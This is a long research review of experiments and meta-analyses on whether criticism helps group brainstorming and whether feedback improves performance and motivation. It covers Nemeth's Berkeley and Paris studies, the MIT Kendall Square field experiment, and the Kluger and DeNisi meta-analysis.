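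The 20 per cent figure comes from an article against brainstorming by Jonah Lehrer in the *New Yorker*, which The Aquila Report reposted. Lehrer described only the Berkeley groups. He wrote that brainstorming groups slightly outperformed those without instructions, while debate groups were "the most creative by far" and had nearly 20 per cent more ideas. In Berkeley, however, it was the brainstorming groups that had nearly 20 per cent more ideas than the minimal groups, those without brainstorming or debate instructions. Whatever its source, Lehrer's figure matches that difference. SmartBrief made the claim more definite by stating that the debaters had nearly 20 per cent more ideas than people who used traditional brainstorming.

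Lehrer also wrote that people in the debate condition each added seven ideas after the session, while those in the other two conditions added three. The actual averages in Berkeley were about two for debate, fewer than two for brainstorming and one for the minimal condition. He exaggerated the numbers and gave brainstorming the same figure as the minimal condition, although brainstorming was much closer to debate.

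Berkun's *In Defense of Brainstorming* objects to Lehrer's article on the grounds that the debate groups also received brainstorming instructions, with one change, so their success can't prove brainstorming useless. The objection is fair, but Berkun's figures for the two conditions (28.4 and 24.5 ideas) don't match the working paper either.

### Three explanations

Nemeth and colleagues offer three reasons why an invitation to criticize might help. People may worry less about being judged, because criticism is less of a personal insult when the group has agreed to welcome it. They may find it liberating to do something that is normally impolite. Competing views may also make people think more, and in more directions, which Nemeth and colleagues consider the most likely reason.

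The first two explanations require only permission, since a group could benefit from feeling free to criticize even if no one did. The third requires members to actually disagree, so recording the sessions could have helped separate it from the others.

If the first explanation is right and permission to criticize reduces the fear of being judged, members of debate groups should have held back fewer ideas. In Berkeley, however, they reported significantly more unexpressed ideas than members of minimal groups, and slightly more than members of brainstorming groups. This is only mild evidence against the explanation, since people also leave ideas unsaid when a lively argument gives them no chance to speak. In Paris, members of brainstorming groups held back significantly fewer ideas than members of minimal groups, as Osborn would have predicted.

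### Dissent and criticism

Nemeth prefers the third explanation because of her research on minority dissent, in which one person or a small minority openly disagrees with the rest of a group. She argues that people who learn that a majority disagrees with them look at the matter from the majority's side and search for reasons why the majority is right. People who hear a minority disagree seldom adopt its view, but they start to consider the matter from several sides, so dissent can be useful even when the dissenter is wrong.

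In one of Nemeth's experiments, as Lehrer describes it, pairs of people named the colours of slides in shades of blue. In some pairs, one person was a confederate who gave wrong answers. When participants later said what the colours brought to mind, those who had heard the wrong answers gave more original associations to blue, such as "jazz" instead of the predictable "sky". The LessWrong forum post *criticism catalyzes analytical thinking in groups* cites this experiment as evidence that criticism makes people more creative.

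But the confederate had not criticized anyone's associations. Dissent means holding a different view, which doesn't require finding fault with anyone's idea. If a group is discussing roads and one student says the Bay Area's real problem is where its houses are, that student is dissenting and gives the others something new to think about. Saying that a road toll would never work is criticism, which may or may not give them anything new. The research on dissent supports the first kind of contribution more than the second.

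Many of the other studies that Nemeth and colleagues cite concern judgment and decisions rather than the production of ideas. Postmes, Spears and Cihangir found in 2001 that groups with a norm of critical thinking made better decisions, while a norm of consensus did not improve them. The critical groups placed more value on information that only some members had. This is a good reason to encourage argument when a group has to choose. Osborn also wanted argument at that stage, but on a different day from the one when the group produced its ideas.

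### Devil's advocates

Organizations that want dissent sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a person whose job is to argue against the majority. Nemeth's group compared such advocates with people who sincerely disagreed. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment's procedure. Each participant discussed a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In the conditions with dissent, the third argued for a high sum, either supposedly out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

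The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of further support for the view they already held, whereas real dissent led them to consider other views. One possible reason was that participants didn't know what the advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared real dissent with three kinds of advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose own view was unknown. This time the researchers measured the quantity and quality of solutions, and real dissent led to better results than any of the three advocates.

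In an interview in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains the difference by saying that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. That can't be the full explanation, because one kind of advocate believed in the position and still had less effect. Feinberg and Nemeth suggest a mechanism that fits better, which is that people who hear someone disagree with a majority wonder why that person would risk rejection, and looking for an answer makes them think about the issue from all sides. When an experimenter has assigned the role, the answer is obvious, so people stop looking.

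If this is right, the debate instruction may have weakened the effect Nemeth hoped to produce. Everyone in the debate groups knew that the experimenter had told them all to criticize, so an objection was no longer a sign of courage or strong conviction. Nemeth and colleagues write that they do not mean argument for its own sake, but their instruction did not ask people to raise only objections they believed in. The critics in Connolly and colleagues' groups were also playing a role, but the other members did not know this and could take the objections as sincere.

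Disagreement can also become personal or disruptive. Lee and Seo (2015), in the *Korean Journal of Industrial and Organizational Psychology*, randomly assigned 141 people to brainstorming groups with differences of opinion, interfering behaviour or negative emotion. Individuals were most creative when the conflict consisted only of differences of opinion. Interference and negative emotion both reduced creativity. The experiment had no condition without conflict, so it does not show whether any kind of disagreement is better than none.

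### A second attempt

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 2004 experiment. The closest is a later experiment by Feinberg and Nemeth, which used the same traffic problem and time limit. They noticed that the earlier instructions had only described what studies suggest, so groups might have benefited from having no rules imposed on them, whatever the advice about criticism. They therefore presented the instructions as rules to some groups and as suggestions to others.

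Groups invited to criticize averaged 41.06 ideas, and groups forbidden to criticize averaged 45.82. The difference was not significant, but it was in the opposite direction from the earlier experiment and larger than the difference found at Berkeley in that experiment.

| Average ideas per group | Criticism invited | Criticism banned | Effect of the invitation (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemeth and colleagues, Berkeley | 24.8 | 23.7 | 0.18 |
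| Nemeth and colleagues, Paris | 21.0 | 18.3 | 0.51 |
| Feinberg and Nemeth | 41.1 | 45.8 | -0.48 |

The average of the three effects, weighted by precision, is a *d* of 0.03, with a plausible range from about -0.4 to 0.4. So far, then, telling a group to criticize has no detectable effect on how many ideas it produces compared with telling it not to. A moderate effect in either direction is still possible, and with only three comparisons the average could easily change.

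Feinberg and Nemeth's groups produced far more ideas than those in the earlier experiment, although they had three people talking instead of four. One difference is that a confederate recorded the ideas in their experiment, whereas participants did so in the earlier one. If those participants missed many ideas, the earlier averages are less reliable than they look.

The later experiment also provides the quality ratings missing from the first. On a scale from 1 to 5, ideas averaged 2.77 for creativity when the experimenter had invited criticism and 2.80 when he had banned it. The three best ideas in each group averaged 3.65 and 3.70 respectively. Both differences are tiny and favour the ban, so they do not support the idea that criticism leads to fewer but better ideas.

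The difference between rules and suggestions, which Feinberg and Nemeth emphasise most, was small too. Ideas averaged 2.82 with suggestions and 2.75 with rules, and the best three averaged 3.76 and 3.60. Students in the suggestion groups reported feeling freer to ignore the instructions. Feinberg and Nemeth speculate that the word "rules" makes people think conventionally, or that remembering rules takes up attention they could have given to ideas. They tested neither possibility. If attention were the problem, groups would probably have produced fewer ideas under rules, but the numbers were almost the same (43 and 44). Judging by these results, a facilitator who presents the advice as optional loses little and may get slightly better ideas.

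Henningsen and Henningsen studied groups that received no rules. They asked 188 American students, in groups of three or four, to think of uses for a typewriter, and then had each student rate how far the group had followed each of Osborn's rules. Building on others' ideas was the only rule significantly associated with more ideas. Withholding evaluation was also associated with more ideas, by 0.4 per person for each point on a six-point scale, but this could be due to chance (*p* = .087).

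Henningsen and Henningsen infer that groups can pay less attention to avoiding evaluation. Their method doesn't really support that conclusion, because the analysis included a separate term for every group and so compared members only with others in the same group. It shows whether students who noticed less evaluation than their teammates contributed more ideas, but not whether groups with less evaluation produced more. The students' ratings may also reflect how teammates responded to their ideas, since people are more likely to remember objections to their own suggestions.

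Inviting criticism may also help some groups and harm others, and an average effect near zero would hide this. *Cooperative Criticism*, a later field experiment, found that the effect of the invitation depended on whether the setting was cooperative or competitive.

### A pause in the debate

Groups can also pause their debate partway through. *Why quiet reflection improves development performance* (Stam, de Vet and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment from the Rotterdam School of Management in which 206 business and economics students in 45 teams had to solve an organizational problem as part of a course. Randomly chosen teams first debated the problem, then stopped while each member thought up ideas alone and in silence, and finally discussed the ideas and turned them into a finished concept. The other teams debated without this pause.

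Teams that paused produced 53 per cent more ideas, and their ideas fell into 47 per cent more categories. The effect on the number of original ideas was much weaker. But in teams with at least one very introverted member, the pause increased the number of ideas, categories and original ideas. *The effects of thinking in silence on creativity and innovation* (De Vet, 2007) describes what appears to be the same experiment and adds that the teams already existed and worked on a real problem on their campus, so the result is less open to the complaint that brainstorming studies use strangers and silly problems.

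The 53 per cent gain is far larger than the 9 per cent advantage of debate groups over brainstorming groups in Nemeth's experiment. Comparing percentages between experiments with different tasks is risky, but the difference is consistent with the Tübingen finding that groups lose a large share of their ideas when members have to wait for a turn. During the pause nobody had to wait, and nobody could be interrupted or see a colleague frown. The experiment cannot show how much each of these contributed, so it is not evidence that criticism had been holding the other teams back. It does show that a team can debate and still produce a long list of ideas.

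Few experiments on idea generation follow the ideas through to final concepts. Stam, de Vet and colleagues (2013) did so in *Suspending Group Debate and Developing Concepts*. They found that teams with more original and more varied ideas developed more innovative concepts, and that more varied ideas also went with more comprehensive concepts. The number of ideas did not explain the quality of the concepts. The researchers assigned the pause in debate at random, but not the variety or originality of the ideas, so abler teams may have done better at every stage. The finding is still a reason to be wary of relying on idea counts.

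In two laboratory experiments reported in De Vet's dissertation, he and Carsten De Dreu had people think of new uses for an object, either aloud or in silence. Those who thought aloud came up with as many uses as the others, but judges found their ideas less original. In the second experiment, the loss of originality was greatest among people who were sensitive to what others thought of them and poor at adapting to it. De Vet and De Dreu attribute the loss to the feeling of having an audience. Nemeth and colleagues only counted ideas, so they could not have detected such a loss in any of their groups.

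## Criticism in cooperative and competitive groups, the Cambridge field experiment

In *Cooperative Criticism* (2021), Jared Curhan, Tatiana Labuzova and Aditi Mehta of MIT tested whether inviting criticism helps some groups and harms others, which would explain why it has almost no effect on average. They predicted that criticism would make groups more creative when members' goals were aligned and less creative when members were competing.

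Walsh, in *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming?* (2021), traces the project to a *New Yorker* article that surprised Curhan by claiming that criticism might be good for creativity. This was probably Lehrer's article, which *Cooperative Criticism* cites and which got Nemeth's numbers wrong. The project produced one of the more realistic experiments on the subject.

### The Kendall Square sessions

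MIT was planning to expand into Kendall Square, near its campus in Cambridge, Massachusetts. People disagreed about housing for graduate students, commercial development and gentrification. Curhan and his colleagues recruited more than 400 people who had taken part in public forums about the plans, according to *When Criticism Helps*, an article from the Program on Negotiation, a research centre at Harvard. They included local residents, people who worked nearby, and MIT students, staff and alumni.

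The participants formed about 100 groups of roughly four people and brainstormed for 20 minutes. The researchers asked every group to list as many ideas as possible and promised to share the ideas with the project's planners. Participants therefore cared about the problem and had some hope of influencing the outcome, unlike students asked to list uses for a brick.

The researchers told half of the groups that experts had long warned against criticism in brainstorming, and asked them to "be careful not to criticize anyone else's ideas". They told the rest that, contrary to conventional wisdom, most recent studies suggested they "should feel free to criticize each other's ideas".

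The researchers also varied the task. In the cooperative condition, groups only had to produce ideas. These groups expected all their ideas to go to the planning committee, whatever their merit, according to Curhan's own account in *Improve Creative Brainstorming With Constructive Criticism* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2022). In the competitive condition, groups also had to agree on one idea to highlight as the most promising.

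Experts in urban planning rated the ideas for creativity. The table gives the difference that encouraging criticism made, compared with discouraging it.

| Task | Number of ideas | Rated creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (produce ideas only) | 16% more | 17% higher |
| Competitive (also highlight one idea) | 16% fewer | 23% lower |

Walsh adds that the cooperative groups encouraged to criticize were the most creative of all. If he means the experts' ratings, the competitive groups encouraged to criticize must have scored at least 10 per cent below the cooperative groups that avoided criticism. If the score of those cooperative groups is set at 100, encouraging criticism raised it to 117. Competitive groups that avoided criticism therefore scored below 117, and encouraging criticism lowered their score by 23 per cent, to below about 90.

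The higher ratings matter more than the longer lists. By the formula for the best of *n* ideas, going from 20 ideas to 23 raises the expected best by only about 0.06 standard deviations, while a rise in average quality raises it by the same amount as the average. Feinberg and Nemeth had found no such gain in creativity. The percentage gains in creativity depend on where the rating scale starts, so they need some caution. A rise from 3.0 to 3.5 is 17 per cent, but if the same scale were renumbered to start one point lower, the rise would be from 2.0 to 2.5, or 25 per cent.

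### How much a hundred groups can show

Curhan and his colleagues' main prediction was that the effect of criticism would depend on the type of task (an interaction). An experiment of this size is better at detecting a reversal of that effect between conditions than at measuring the effect in either condition alone.

With four equal conditions, each would contain about 25 groups. If criticism helped cooperative groups by *d* = 0.5, a comparison of two conditions that size would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time. If it also harmed competitive groups by the same amount, the two effects would differ by one standard deviation, and a test would detect that difference about 70% of the time. The field experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the effect of criticism depends on the task than it is of the exact size of the benefit or harm.

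Every group heard an instruction about criticism, so the experiment can't show whether cooperative groups gained from the encouragement or lost something by trying to be careful. The two instructions also differed in tone. One asked people to be careful, while the other invited them to break with conventional wisdom, which might itself encourage unusual ideas. But tone alone can't explain the reversal, because the experiment used the same two instructions in the cooperative and competitive conditions.

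### The same criticism from a colleague and from an opponent

Curhan and his colleagues controlled what they told the groups, but not what members then said to each other. A member of a cooperative group might have said that a park would be hard to pay for, while a member of a competitive group might have called the park a stupid idea. In that case, criticism could have helped cooperative groups because it was kinder or more useful than the criticism in competitive groups.

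To deal with this problem, the researchers ran a laboratory study in which the criticism was always worded the same. Participants read about a wage dispute from the union's side, in which the union and management disagreed about whether the company's profits would rise or fall. They then imagined brainstorming with a partner, who was either a fellow union member (the cooperative condition) or a representative of management (the competitive condition). The partner criticized their proposal by saying, "That idea doesn't make any sense." Curhan explains in MIT Sloan Management Review that the researchers chose this sentence because it can sound like either a request to elaborate or an insult.

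Walsh writes that every participant received this criticism, but the Program on Negotiation describes a comparison group of participants whose partner did not criticize them. The researchers would have needed such a group to measure the effect of criticism.

Participants next listed options for settling the dispute. The researchers looked for contingent contracts, in which the terms depend on what happens later. For example, workers might get a 9 per cent raise if profits go up and 3 per cent if they go down. Both sides can accept such a deal because each expects its own forecast to come true. Curhan and his colleagues consider this solution creative because it is not obvious.

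People criticized by a fellow union member were about twice as likely to propose a contingent contract as people whose fellow member did not criticize them. Criticism from management made people somewhat less likely to propose one. The same words can therefore have different effects depending on who says them. Kinder wording cannot explain the laboratory result and is not needed to explain the field result, although criticism may still have been kinder in the cooperative groups in Cambridge.

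The study also suggests that criticism doesn't have to be informative to make people look for another solution, at least when they trust the critic's motives. In the experiments with planted critics, an objection might have helped by pointing out a problem that someone could solve. In this study, people who heard "That idea doesn't make any sense" from a colleague did better, although the remark doesn't identify a problem.

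Trust may explain the result more simply than the explanation Curhan and his colleagues propose. A fellow union member who wants the same raise has no reason to reject a good proposal, so their criticism suggests that the proposal is weak. A manager may be bargaining, so a sensible union member would give the manager's criticism less weight. If so, people ignore an opponent's criticism rather than suffer from it, which fits the small drop. The fellow union member also belongs to the participant's own group, and people generally accept criticism better from insiders than from outsiders, even without competition.

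No participant had a real partner, and the study measured only one kind of solution, contingent contracts. Someone who already knew about these contracts could propose one without being creative.

### From the situation to the ideas

Curhan and his colleagues explain their results by what psychologists call goal interdependence, the way one person's success affects another's. They draw on the work of Morton Deutsch, who published a theory of cooperation and competition in 1949. When goals are cooperatively linked, members succeed or fail together. When goals are competitively linked, one member's success makes another's less likely. The explanation has four steps:

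1. The situation leads people to see their goals as shared or opposed.
2. People who share a goal take criticism as an attempt to help, while people who compete take it as an attack.
3. Criticism that feels like an attack starts a conflict in the group.
4. Conflict makes people closed-minded and less creative, whereas criticism without conflict makes them think in new directions.

The researchers varied the first step by changing the task in Cambridge and the partner in the laboratory. Evidence for the second step comes from the laboratory, where people took the same sentence as constructive from a union member and destructive from management. For the third and fourth steps, the researchers analysed transcripts of the Cambridge sessions. In competitive groups, criticism was associated with more conflict, and conflict with less creativity. In cooperative groups, criticism was associated with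 more creativity and was not linked to conflict. Nemeth's experiment had no record of what members said.

But the researchers did not assign conflict to groups at random, so the links between criticism, conflict and creativity are correlations, even though the differences between the four conditions come from an experiment. Groups with poor ideas may have quarrelled because they were making no progress, or a few stubborn members may have caused both the quarrels and the poor ideas. Criticism and conflict are also hard to tell apart in a transcript, since a reply such as "nobody would want that" could count as either.

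Conflict can explain why criticism harmed competitive groups, but the absence of conflict doesn't explain why cooperative groups did better with criticism than without it. The theory attributes that improvement to criticism making people think more widely, which is also the explanation Nemeth preferred.

### Rivalry or an approaching choice

The competitive groups in Cambridge were competitive because they had to highlight one idea. They did not compete for a prize, either with other groups or among themselves. Members may well have wanted their own idea chosen, especially when a resident and a developer's employee wanted different things for the same piece of land. But a group can also choose an idea without rivalry, and having to choose could do harm by itself.

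A group that will soon have to pick an idea has a reason to start comparing ideas early. If its members are allowed to criticize, they can spend part of their 20 minutes ruling out ideas, which leaves less time to produce new ones. They may also become more cautious, given the preference for feasible ideas that Rietzschel and Nijstad describe. If the Cambridge groups applied this preference while still producing ideas, they would have produced fewer and less creative ones. The ban on criticism would have prevented this by delaying the choice.

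People who have to agree on one idea have more to argue about, even if they all want the best outcome for the neighbourhood, so the conflict in the transcripts is not conclusive evidence.

The two tasks also gave criticism different consequences. Cooperative groups sent every idea to the planners, so an objection could not eliminate any of them, whereas in competitive groups an objection could take away an idea's place at the top. People may find it easier to enjoy an argument when nothing depends on who wins. If so, the favorable result for cooperative groups would apply less well to workplaces, where criticism often decides whether anyone pursues an idea.

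The laboratory study is the best evidence that rivalry matters separately from choice. Participants did not have to pick a best idea. The union and management would eventually have to settle on something, but this was true whichever partner a participant had, so it cannot explain the difference between partners. However, the study mainly found a benefit of criticism from colleagues and only a slight harm from opponents. The large harm in Cambridge could still come mostly from the upcoming choice.

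An experiment could separate the effects of rivalry and of having to choose an idea by varying them independently. Some groups would choose one idea and share a reward if the planners liked it, so members would have no reason to compete. Other groups would make no choice, but the member with the best-rated idea would win a prize. If criticism reduces creativity because of rivalry, it should do so only in the groups with the individual prize. If it reduces creativity because the group will have to choose an idea, it should do so only in the groups that make a choice.

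The answer matters for the advice managers receive. In Walsh's article, Curhan suggests that a facilitator remind people that they are on the same team and will all benefit if the project succeeds. Neither study tested such a reminder, and it would not help much if the harm comes from the upcoming choice among ideas. Another suggestion, in MIT Sloan Management Review, is to have one team produce ideas, with criticism encouraged, and another team choose among them. This division would deal with both problems.

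If the approaching choice caused the drop in creativity, the experiment supports Osborn's rule more strongly than its main result suggests. Most groups that brainstorm at work have to choose something afterwards, so the competitive condition is closer to an ordinary meeting than the cooperative one is. Still, the drop in average creativity doesn't show that competitive groups that criticized highlighted a worse idea, since criticism may have helped them choose from a poorer list.

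### Fit with earlier and later research

MIT Sloan's *Does criticism help or hinder creativity in brainstorming?* (2020) quotes Curhan as saying that the research helps reconcile the long debate about criticism, but the research does so only in part. Nemeth's groups in Berkeley and Paris, and the later groups of Feinberg and Nemeth, only had to produce ideas. They were all cooperative by the definition used in Cambridge, so encouraging criticism should have helped every group.

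| Experiment, groups that only produced ideas | Ideas with criticism encouraged, compared with discouraged |
|---|---|
| Nemeth and colleagues, Berkeley | 5% more |
| Nemeth and colleagues, Paris | 15% more |
| Feinberg and Nemeth | 10% fewer |
| Curhan and colleagues, cooperative groups | 16% more |

Three of the four results are in the predicted direction, but Feinberg and Nemeth's is not. The difference between cooperation and competition can't explain this exception, but chance could, since none of the three earlier differences was significant.

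Both tests of the theory come from the team that proposed it. The publisher's page for *Cooperative Criticism* lists thirteen later works that cite it, in journals as different as *Learning and Instruction* and *One Health Outlook*, but the citations alone don't show that anyone has repeated the experiments. Curhan's MIT publication list, which runs to 2022, includes no further experiments on criticism in brainstorming. An independent replication of the field experiment that separated the choice from the rivalry would be more useful than another study using the same two tasks.

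According to an editorial, *Exploring goal-directed behavior through creativity* (2024), Hoever and colleagues found that negative feedback made teams more creative when members had different information, because they shared and combined more of it. Teams whose members all had the same information benefited from positive feedback instead. Participants in the Cambridge experiment ranged from local residents to MIT staff and probably knew different things about Kendall Square, so that variety may account for some of the benefit of criticism in the cooperative groups. A cooperative team of people with the same training might gain less from criticism.

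## When feedback lowers performance, the Kluger and DeNisi meta-analysis

Experiments on criticism of ideas are few and mostly small, but psychologists have made hundreds of comparisons to test the broader question of whether people do a task better after hearing how they are doing. Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined these comparisons in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996). Feedback improved performance on average, but more than a third of the effects were negative. These negative effects are not evidence that criticism backfires.

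### The belief that feedback always helps

Psychologists had long assumed that feedback improves performance. *Feedback Interventions* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1998) traces the assumption to Edward Thorndike, who early in the twentieth century treated positive feedback as a reward and negative feedback as a punishment. On this view, both should improve performance, because rewards strengthen correct behaviour and punishments weaken incorrect behaviour. Thorndike knew that school grades could impede learning, but he attributed this to their vagueness and to the comparison with other pupils.

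In 1956 Ammons reviewed fifty years of research and concluded that knowing one's results increases both learning and motivation. One of his sources, Pressey, had worked with a mechanical device that immediately showed students whether their multiple-choice answers were right. Ammons reported that the device usually improved learning but omitted that it had made students worse at learning Russian vocabulary. He also took people's wish to hear feedback as evidence that it improves their work, although a student can want to see a grade and learn nothing from it. In 1988 another team called the benefit of feedback "one of the most accepted principles in psychology".

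### The 607 comparisons

Kluger and DeNisi looked for studies that compared people who received feedback with people who received none. They excluded studies that combined feedback with another treatment, because the other treatment might have caused the effect. A study also had to measure performance, include at least ten participants and report enough figures to calculate an effect size. CEBMa's *REA Feedback Main Findings*, an evidence summary for managers, gives the final sample as 131 controlled studies with 12,652 participants. These studies yielded 607 effect sizes based on 23,663 observations, so many participants must have contributed more than one observation.

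Feedback improved performance by an average of *d* = 0.41. If scores follow a bell curve, about 66 per cent of people who receive feedback do better than the average person who receives none.

The effects varied widely around this average. Their variance was 0.97, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.98, more than twice the average. A bell curve with that average and spread would have 34 per cent of the effects below zero, and the actual share was 38 per cent.

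Chance can produce negative results even when a treatment always helps, especially in small studies, and these effects were based on an average of only 39 observations each. But Kluger and DeNisi estimated that sampling error accounted for a variance of 0.09. If feedback had the same true effect of 0.41 everywhere, that much sampling error would make only about 9 per cent of the results negative. Subtracting this variance from the total variance leaves a standard deviation of 0.94 for the true effects, and about a third of them would still be negative.

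These calculations are rough. The effects don't follow a bell curve exactly, and each study contributed between four and five of them on average, so one unusual procedure could produce several negative results. A negative effect means that people who received feedback did worse than people who did not, though both groups may have improved with practice. On the same bell curve, about a quarter of the effects fall below -0.2, so the difference was not always trivial.

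### Why this is not a result about criticism

Kluger and DeNisi counted praise, test scores and correct answers as feedback, as well as criticism. Some of the negative effects therefore came from telling people that they had done well. On average, telling people that they had failed and telling them that they had succeeded did not differ in their effects on performance. The 38 per cent is therefore no more a reason for managers to stop criticizing than a reason to stop praising.

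Most of the tasks were also not creative. They included memory, reaction-time and rule-following tasks, where performance means speed or accuracy. Feedback may affect originality differently, but the meta-analysis cannot show whether it does.

The finding about success and failure is surprising because people react differently to the two. Kluger and DeNisi suggest that feedback sets off two reactions at once. Suppose three typists aim for 60 words a minute, and they hear that they reached 80, 40 and 61. The first is pleased and the second isn't, because this reaction depends on the direction of the gap. But both are more aroused than the third, because arousal depends only on the gap's size. The two reactions may affect performance in different ways, which would leave no simple difference between the effects of good and bad news.

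Kluger and DeNisi raise the possibility that pleasant feelings help creativity and arousal hurts it. As with expected evaluation, an average near zero may also result from opposite effects on different people canceling out.

### Feedback intervention theory

Kluger and DeNisi proposed a theory to explain when feedback helps and when it does harm. It starts from the idea that people compare their results with a standard. A student who wants 70 per cent for an essay and gets 55 notices the gap and wants to close it.

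She can do so by working harder, giving up on getting good marks, deciding that 55 is good enough, or deciding that the marker was wrong. Only working harder is likely to improve her next essay. According to the theory, people work harder mainly when the goal is clear, they are committed to it and they believe they will eventually succeed. Someone who beats the standard can aim higher next time or put in less effort.

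People can attend to only a few gaps at a time, and a gap that nobody attends to has no effect on behaviour. The theory therefore depends on where feedback directs attention, and it distinguishes three levels:

- At the lowest level, people think about the details of the task, such as how to order the paragraphs of an essay.
- At the middle level, they think about the task as a whole and how much effort to put into it. This is where attention normally is while people work.
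- At the highest level, they think about themselves, for example whether they are clever or what the marker thinks of them.

Feedback can move attention toward the self or away from it. If a student's attention moves toward herself while she is writing an essay, she has less left for the essay, and her emotions may interfere with her writing. She may also switch to a different goal, such as feeling competent again, which she can reach by doing something she is already good at. Kluger and DeNisi therefore predicted that feedback becomes less effective the closer attention gets to the self.

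Attention to details helps if the student can find out what to change, but if the feedback gives no clue, she may try one wrong remedy after another. Attention to the self can improve performance on simple tasks, just as an audience can, because an easy task leaves attention to spare and the wish to look good adds effort.

Feedback might improve one part of a performance while harming another. Kluger and DeNisi describe a master's thesis by Kairi (1996) in which people had to pick out the light farthest from two others and press its key. When an experimenter sat beside them, they moved their hand faster but took slightly longer to start moving. The delay could be due to chance, and Kairi varied the presence of an observer rather than feedback. It is still worth testing whether feedback causes such a trade-off, because a single performance score would hide it.

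### What made feedback more or less effective

Kluger and DeNisi tested the theory by comparing average effects across kinds of feedback and task. *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) reprints the main figures. The comparisons cover only part of the 607 effects, so both averages in a row can be below the overall average of 0.41.

| Feature | Average *d* with the feature | Average *d* without it, or with little of it |
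|---|---|---|
| Feedback is discouraging | -0.14 | 0.33 |
| Feedback threatens self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Feedback contains praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Task is complex | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Feedback comes from a computer | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Feedback gives the correct answer | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Feedback shows change since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| People have a specific, difficult goal | 0.51 | 0.30 |

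The first three rows fit the theory well. Discouraging feedback, threats to self-esteem and praise all draw attention to the self, and all were associated with weak or negative effects. Praise is the most informative of the three, because a theory in which only unpleasant feedback does harm would not predict its weak effect. The average effect with praise was still slightly positive. People who were praised did about as well as people who got no feedback, so praise mainly kept feedback from helping rather than lowering performance.

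Discouraging feedback is the only kind in the table with a negative average, and it is the closest the meta-analysis comes to showing that criticism backfires. But negative feedback, such as "You got four of ten right, and here are the other six answers," need not discourage anyone. Negative feedback as a whole was no worse than positive feedback, so the harm seems to come from how some critics deliver bad news.

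The next rows also fit this explanation. Feedback from a computer gives people less reason to wonder what somebody thinks of them. Correct answers and comparisons with earlier attempts direct attention to the task, as do goals, which give people a standard for their work. Kluger and DeNisi advise managers to use feedback only together with goals, and to test whether it works rather than assume it does.

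Feedback helped less when the task was complex or unfamiliar, which isn't encouraging for anyone who comments on research. The people "who probably need feedback the most benefit the least" from the usual kinds, and a beginner with a difficult project is at a disadvantage on both counts. The average of 0.03 combines feedback of every kind, including much that is inadvisable under the theory, so some kinds may still help such people.

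Kluger and DeNisi's comparisons between studies have an important weakness, because the studies were not randomly assigned to use praise or a computer. Researchers who used computers may also have chosen simpler tasks, which could explain the better results. The differences are also modest compared with the total spread. If the averages of two equally large groups of studies differ by 0.5, each is only 0.25 from their common average, whereas the standard deviation of all effects was almost 1. Most of the variation remains unexplained, and *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* describes the role of task characteristics as "still poorly understood".

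### Two comments on the same proposal

Suppose a young researcher wants to find out whether a reading programme works. She proposes to invite pupils to join and compare those who accept with those who decline. Two colleagues notice that the plan is seriously flawed, because keen readers are more likely to join and would do better even if the programme were useless.

The first tells her, "Pupils who volunteer may already be better readers, so you would find a difference even if the programme did nothing. How could you choose the pupils to avoid this?" The second tells her, "That's a beginner's mistake. I'd have expected you to know about volunteers by now."

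Both comments are negative and refer to the same flaw. The first compares the plan with a standard for plans, that only the programme should be able to cause a difference. She can meet that standard by working on the details, perhaps by drawing lots among the volunteers, and the comment contains most of what she needs to do so.

The second comment compares the researcher with a standard for researchers. Drawing lots would still improve her plan, but it would not remove the impression that she is behind. She might do more to remove it by dropping the project, deciding that the colleague is arrogant, or proposing something so conventional that nobody can object. If she does think about the plan, she has to think about her reputation at the same time.

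A compliment could have a similar effect. If a third colleague told her she was obviously very talented, she would again think about herself and would not learn that the plan was flawed.

The theory predicts a better second draft after the first comment, but the example does not test that prediction. The two comments also differ in how much they explain, as idea-directed and person-directed criticism usually do. Several experimenters have since tested the theory on creative tasks.

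### Negative feedback and interest in the task

Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis combined all kinds of feedback and examined their effect on performance. Fong, Patall and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Negative Feedback on Intrinsic Motivation*, studied only negative feedback and asked whether it makes people less interested in a task. They defined negative feedback as a person's negative evaluation of someone else's products, performance or attributes, which is almost exactly what criticism means in this report.

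A later meta-analysis covered 78 studies from 1972 to 2016 that randomly assigned people to receive negative feedback or something else. Researchers measured interest by asking people how much they enjoyed the task, or by timing how long they continued with it when free to stop.

Fong and colleagues calculated each average twice, once assuming that every study measures the same true effect and once allowing the true effect to differ between studies. The second average is more believable because the results varied far more than chance would explain. The effect size in the table, Hedges' *g*, is *d* with a small correction for sample size. Asterisks mark significant results.

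| Negative feedback compared with | Outcome | Samples | One true effect | Varying true effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or no feedback | Interest | 45 | 0.07 | -0.06 |
| Positive feedback | Interest | 100 | -0.37* | -0.36* |
| Neutral or no feedback | Perceived competence | 8 | -0.48* | -0.51 |
| Positive feedback | Perceived competence | 36 | -0.90* | -1.00* |

People told they had done badly were on average about as interested in the task as people given no feedback. People who were praised were more interested than either group, which suggests that praise raised interest more than criticism lowered it. Criticism seems to have lowered people's opinion of their own ability more than it lowered their interest.

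In the seven samples with interest measured both before and after feedback, interest fell by 0.44 after negative feedback but did not change significantly in people who received neutral feedback or none. These samples come from only three studies, so they don't outweigh the other 38, but they are a reason not to treat the average of zero as settled.

Published studies alone also give too favourable an impression of criticism. Under the second method, negative feedback raised interest by 0.23 in published studies and lowered it by 0.24 in unpublished ones. Fong and colleagues write that this difference is significant only under the first method, although their own figures show it as significant under both.

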